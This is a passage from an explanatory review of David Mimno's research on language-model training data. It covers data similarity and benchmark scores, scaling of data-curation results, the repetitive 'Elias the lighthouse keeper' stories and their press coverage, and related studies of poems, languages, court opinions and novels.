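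The main test used multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of problems. Across 30 combinations of similarity measure, model and prompting method, no correlation between similarity and accuracy was statistically significant. For the model Pythia-6.9B, the correlation between its score on a task and the task's similarity to documents in the Pile was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The similarity measures also didn't agree with one another. Within a task, the questions the model answered correctly were no closer to its training text than the ones it got wrong.

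The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. With 30 comparisons, some are likely to look significant by chance, so the researchers required a p-value below 0.0017 instead of the usual 0.05. The word-pair measure had a correlation of −0.67 with the accuracy of Flan-T5 XL, the best model they tested. The assumption predicts a negative correlation here, because this measure is higher when texts differ more. The p-value was 0.005, which would have been significant if this had been the only comparison. Yauney and colleagues say their results make it unlikely that similarity is the most important factor but do not disprove the assumption. In response, *LMD3* (2024) argues that the right measure can explain a significant part of the variation in performance.

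A later project at Apple seems to point the other way. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for choosing web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions:

1. Convert more than 14,000 benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into embeddings.
2. For each question, rank the documents by similarity. A document's score depends on the best rank it gets from any question.
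3. Train a simple classifier to predict these scores, apply it to the whole collection and keep the top 10% of the text.

The team used questions from the benchmarks' training sets and tested on separate questions. Their models matched those trained with the best existing filters while using 35% to 55% of the computation. The choice of target benchmark also had a large effect. A model trained on text selected for TriviaQA, a trivia test, scored 48.8% on that test, compared with 21.7% for a model trained on text selected for WinoGrande, a test of language understanding.

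These findings mostly don't conflict, because the two groups made different comparisons. The Apple researchers kept the task fixed and changed the corpus. Yauney, Reif and Mimno kept the model fixed and compared tasks, which differ in difficulty for many other reasons. Suppose relevant text adds five points to any task, but the scores without it range from 30 to 90. Training on similar text would then help on every task, but similarity would still be a poor predictor of which tasks have the highest scores. When Yauney and his co-authors held the task fixed, in the translation experiment, similarity helped. They also proposed training on corpora built to be more or less similar to a task, which is essentially what the Apple team did.

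The Apple results show that similarity can help in choosing training text, but how a developer measures it matters. In the Apple tests, choosing documents close to any one question gave an average score of 62.2, against 58.2 for choosing the documents closest on average to all the questions. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, cite earlier work on C4 and the Pile in which standard embedding similarity did no better than choosing documents at random.

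Matching can also lower scores on other tests. Models trained on data that the Apple team matched to ten standard benchmarks averaged 44.2 on a different set of tests, while models trained on data chosen with a general-purpose filter averaged 46.3. This fits the *Pretrainer's Guide*'s advice to use varied sources for a general model.

### What still holds for larger models

The *Guide*'s models are tiny by current standards. But developers still use small models to choose training text for large ones, so they need to know when the results carry over. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of preparing a corpus and found that how these ranked could depend on the learning rate, which sets how far the model's parameters move at each step.

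They explain this with an approximation for the change in a model's error after one step:

change in error ≈ −ηa + η²b

Here η is the learning rate, a is larger when learning from the training text also helps with the test text, and b represents side effects that become important when steps are large. Suppose corpus A has a = 10 and b = 1,000, while corpus B has a = 8 and b = 200. With η = 0.001, A reduces the error by 0.009 and B by 0.0078, so A looks better. With η = 0.005, A reduces it by 0.025 and B by 0.035, so B looks better.

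In the experiments, small models trained with ordinary learning rates ranked the corpora differently from larger models whose settings the team had tuned for each corpus, with a rank correlation below 0.75. The correlation rose above 0.92 when the small models used much lower learning rates.

Longpre and colleagues used the same standard settings for all their 1.5-billion-parameter models and had no budget to repeat the runs, so small differences between their results are unreliable. For example, the quality filter that kept 73% of C4 and gained 1.2% isn't clearly better than the one that kept 84% and gained 1.0%. Large differences are more believable, such as the loss of 4.8% without Common Crawl compared with 0.1% without code. The toxicity pattern is also more believable, because the average score fell at each step from the mildest of the five cut-offs to the strictest. But the largest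 model that Wang and colleagues trained had only a billion parameters, so their study can't show whether any of this is true of models hundreds of times larger.

The best cut-offs almost certainly change with scale. In the Apple experiments, the best share of text to keep rose from 3% for small training runs to 30% for runs with 1,000 times as much computation. Matlin and colleagues also cite studies in which unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text once the filtered pages had to be repeated many times in training. The figure of 91% from the *Guide* would therefore be a poor choice for a developer today, but the paper's support for mild filtering and varied sources has held up fairly well.

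The toxicity results have a further weakness because the team used Perspective both to choose which text to remove and to score the models' output. The team may therefore have partly measured how well a model avoids text that Perspective labels toxic. Perspective sometimes labels harmless text as toxic, and human readers might have seen a smaller improvement.

The trade-off may also depend on deleting whole documents. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Coalson and others that deleted half the documents, starting with those that contributed most to toxic output. This reduced toxicity by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability. Discouraging the model from learning roughly 2% of individual words or word fragments reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency. This suggests that developers can reduce toxic output with much less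 damage to the model than the *Guide* implies. The experiment doesn't establish whether such a model could still recognize abuse.

The *Guide* and the Apple project both used English text. Developers of a multilingual corpus also have to decide how much of each language to include, and good text is scarce in many languages. Longpre and colleagues mostly tested models after fine-tuning them for a task, whereas most people now use a model by giving it instructions. The team expected similar results with that kind of use but didn't check. The Apple researchers tested their models without fine-tuning, but they didn't check whether the gains last through post-training either.

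## Studies of finished language models, and Mimno's published positions

Few universities can afford to pretrain a model of the size people now use, and most companies keep their training text private, so much of Mimno's recent work starts from finished models. He and his co-authors ask several models the same questions and compare the answers, or search public training data and user logs. This is a cheap way to study current systems, but the researchers can't change the training text to see whether the behaviour changes. They have to infer causes from patterns, and several causes may fit the same pattern.

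### The lighthouse stories

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) studies how repetitive AI-written stories are. Hamilton and Mimno used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 7B Thinking. They gave each model five requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", and repeated each request 1,000 times. The resulting 20,000 stories contained 12.8 million words and cost $180 to generate. They chose small models to get more stories for the money. They say that larger models from the same families write similar stories, but give no figures.

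To find out what was repeating, they had another model list the characters' first names, the settings and the occupations in each story, and checked that every listed word appeared in the story. They kept the words that at least half the models used. They then used a statistical method for finding breaks in a sequence to separate the most common words from the rest, which left 11.

At least one of the 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The other six are "clockmaker", "baker", "fisherman", "librarian", "mayor" and "conductor". Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

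Hamilton and Mimno picked these words because they were common in the stories, which partly explains the high total. The comparison with human writing is more informative. In 272,600 stories from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, "lighthouse" appears in 0.09% and "Elias" in 0.02%. However, the Reddit writers responded to many different prompts, while the models had five nearly identical ones. People told only to write a story would presumably repeat one another more than the Reddit writers did, but it is hard to imagine half of them choosing a lighthouse.

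The paper's abstract reports "little difference between models". This is fair for the setting but not for the names, as the number of uses per million words shows:

| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

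The character name Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories. GPT tends to use Mara and OLMo tends to use Elara, while Claude rarely uses any of the three names. All four models write about lighthouses.

### Searching for a source

The simplest explanation would be that the models are copying something common in their training text. Hamilton and Mimno searched 2,700 contemporary English novels, then the pretraining web pages and post-training examples for OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data. They trained a classifier to pick out the fiction. In a test, about a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were something else, so the counts are approximate.

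The fairest comparison is between OLMo's own stories and the text OLMo learned from. These figures are again uses per million words:

| Word | OLMo's stories | Published novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The two names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or on the web, so post-training is the most likely source of the habit. But OLMo uses "Elara" about 60 times as often as those stories do, and "lighthouse" almost 200 times as often. Classifier errors couldn't explain gaps this large. Whatever the cause, OLMo isn't simply reproducing the proportions in its training text.

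Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contain at least one of the 11 words. The share depends on the stage of training. It is 3.0% in the supervised stage, where the model imitates example answers, and 8.0% in the preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. It reaches 10.9% in reinforcement learning, where the model earns rewards for good answers. (The counts for the three stages add up to 3,010, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the pattern.)

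Hamilton and Mimno had expected most of the stories to come from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, and from datasets based on it. These supply about three quarters of the post-training stories. By the paper's count, 1,803 of them contain one of the 11 words, which is a low rate but still more than half of the 3,053. Some of the smaller datasets have much higher rates. In one, 20.4% of the 1,650 stories contain such a word.

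The rising rates suggest that preferences and rewards amplify the habit, but they don't prove it, partly because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. Preference training depends on how the preferred and rejected answers differ. If lighthouses were equally common in both, the data wouldn't specifically train the model to favour them.

The content of the post-training stories may be part of the reason training favours lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno fitted a ten-topic LDA model to these stories and found a great deal of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Samples they read also contained crude humour and sexual content. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Walsh, 2026) helps to explain this content. Of more than 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT, over a third involved generating fiction, and users were especially drawn to fan fiction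 and erotica. A small number of heavy users produced much of the fiction, some of them repeatedly asking for variations on the same story.

OLMo rarely writes anything like this when someone asks for a story. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, leaving harmless stories about lighthouse keepers as the safest examples to follow, but they leave the question to future work. The idea is plausible, but many stories contain neither cartoon characters nor sex, and it doesn't explain why models settle on lighthouse keepers. A direct test would be to repeat OLMo's post-training without the 3,053 stories, or with the adult material removed, and count the lighthouse stories again.

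### Do larger models and detailed prompts help?

Small models and very short prompts might exaggerate the problem. Thennal and Hatzel (2026) avoided both in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They took 44 detailed prompts from the same Reddit forum, along with stories people had written in response, and gave the prompts to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Judges then read one story and decided which of two others was closer to it as a narrative.

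When people compared a model's story with one by a human and one by a different model, they judged the other model's story closer 91.1% of the time. An automatic method that agreed with the human judges in 82% of cases gave similar results on a much larger set. When it started from a model's story, it picked the human's story as closer in only 9.2% to 16.8% of comparisons. Telling models what to avoid and making their word choices more random did little to reduce this similarity.

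Thennal and Hatzel's study shows that the sameness extends to large models and specific requests, though it doesn't confirm the 11 words because they didn't count lighthouses. It also gives some evidence about the cause, because they tested OLMo after each stage of post-training. After the supervised stage alone, the automatic method matched one OLMo story with another from the same version 62.6% of the time. This was the lowest figure for any model, which fits the idea that later stages narrow the stories further. But the figure for human writers was 30.8%, so much of the narrowing had probably happened before preference training began.

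### How the press reported it

Many readers learned of the study from articles about "Elias Thorne". The software engineer Daniel May had noticed the name in chatbot stories and then on Amazon, where a handbook on alternative cancer treatments lists an Elias Thorne as its author. Several of these articles made the study's findings sound more settled than they are.

Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* reported that Elias the lighthouse keeper appears in two-thirds of the stories. The paper's figure, 66.6%, is the share containing at least one of the words "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper", and Elias appears in barely a quarter. Gizmodo also wrote that the researchers attribute the problem to datasets widely used by AI companies, with WildChat as a possible example, and that safety training may have made harmless stories more prominent. The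 paper presents the safety training explanation as speculation and doesn't establish that widely used datasets caused the problem.

Hamilton, one of the researchers, gave the WildChat explanation in an email quoted in Cole (2026), *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*. The email compares AI models to a family tree with GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT model, at its root. In Hamilton's account, 166 WildChat conversations contain the name Elias, models trained on those conversations copied the style, and developers then used those models to write new training data.

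This could explain how companies that don't share data ended up with the same setting. It is less convincing for the names, since a single source would be more likely to give all the models the same favourite name. It also doesn't explain why 166 conversations in a million, or about one in 6,000, had so much influence. Taub, in *AI Is Obsessed With A Lighthouse Keeper Called Elias Thorne*, suggests "mode collapse", but that is the technical term for a model's output becoming this narrow, not an explanation of the cause. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com was more careful, noting in *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026) that the paper doesn't show that WildChat alone caused the pattern.

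### Poems, languages, court opinions and novels

Mimno had already used a model's answers to investigate its training text in 2023, when he and Lyra D'Souza asked four models to recite 240 poems by American poets. ChatGPT produced 72, Google's PaLM produced 10, and two smaller models, Pythia and GPT-2, produced none. The best predictor of whether ChatGPT could recite a poem was whether the poem had appeared in the Norton Anthology of Poetry, a standard university textbook. In February 2023, ChatGPT would invent a poem when it couldn't recite the one requested, but by July it sometimes refused to recite a poem on copyright grounds. These results are dated, but a refusal still doesn't show whether a model has memorized the text.

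In 2025 Andrea Wen-Yi, Unso Jo and Mimno used a similar approach to study the priorities of Chinese developers. They tested open models from China and the West on Asian languages, including those of China's minorities. If Chinese companies had deliberately collected text in these languages, their models should have had an advantage. The Chinese models were better at Mandarin but otherwise had almost the same strengths and weaknesses as the Western models, with a correlation of 0.93. Some couldn't identify Kazakh or Uyghur, though they were good at French and German. This is probably because both groups rely on similar web text. The scores can't show whether anyone decided to leave the minority languages out.

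Mimno has also used court opinions to study whether scholars can give a model instructions instead of labelling examples. In 2026 he and his co-authors found that frontier models given only prompts, including GPT-5.2, were less accurate at legal classification than a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small model that Google released in 2018. A researcher with a large archive and some expert labels can get better results for less money with the older model.

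In 2025, Hamilton, Hicke, Wilkens and Mimno tested how well seven leading models understood long texts by asking them about novels, including the plot, the world of the story and how much time had passed. None of the models kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), although companies were advertising models that could accept far more. A full-length novel often runs to over 128,000 tokens. Models have changed a great deal since then, so this result may not apply to current ones.

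In a 2026 study, Shengqi Zhu, Mimno and colleagues used 211,000 real queries to examine how users' requests to language models change over time. Unlike surveys, such logs record what people did without a researcher watching. They are harder to interpret, because the models were changing too, and because the experienced users in a log are the ones who found the chatbot useful enough to keep using it.

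### Mimno's published positions

In his own name, Mimno has mostly discussed how scholars can use computers to read large collections, as in the 2018 interview with New. His clearest statement on privacy and copyright is still the research aim he set out in 2017. He does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or government regulation of AI.

Mimno's broadest set of claims is in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, a 2025 essay he wrote with Lauren Klein, Meredith Martin, André Brock, Antoniak, Walsh, Jessica Marie Johnson and Lauren Tilton. They revised it in January 2026. The essay makes eight claims, including that models make words but people make meaning, that generative AI can never be representative, and that limited access to computing power lets corporations take control of research. These are joint positions, and Mimno might put some of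 them differently on his own.

Two of the claims fit the lighthouse study well. One is that not all training data is equivalent, and a few thousand stories may have shaped OLMo's fiction more than millions of web pages did. The other is that openness is not an easy fix. Hamilton and Mimno could search OLMo's training data only because its developers had published it, and even then they couldn't establish the cause.

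The essay also claims that bigger models are not always better. The legal study supports this, but its models differed in training as well as size, since BERT had learned from labelled examples and GPT-5.2 had only instructions. It shows that a small model with good examples can beat a large one without them, but not which would do better if both had the same training. The story research gives more direct support, because the largest models that Thennal and Hatzel tested were still far more repetitive than people. Yet the same study found that these models came closer to human storytelling than the smaller ones did, and in 2023 ChatGPT recited poems that smaller models couldn't. Size helps with some abilities and does little for others, so the claim holds because the essay says only "not always".
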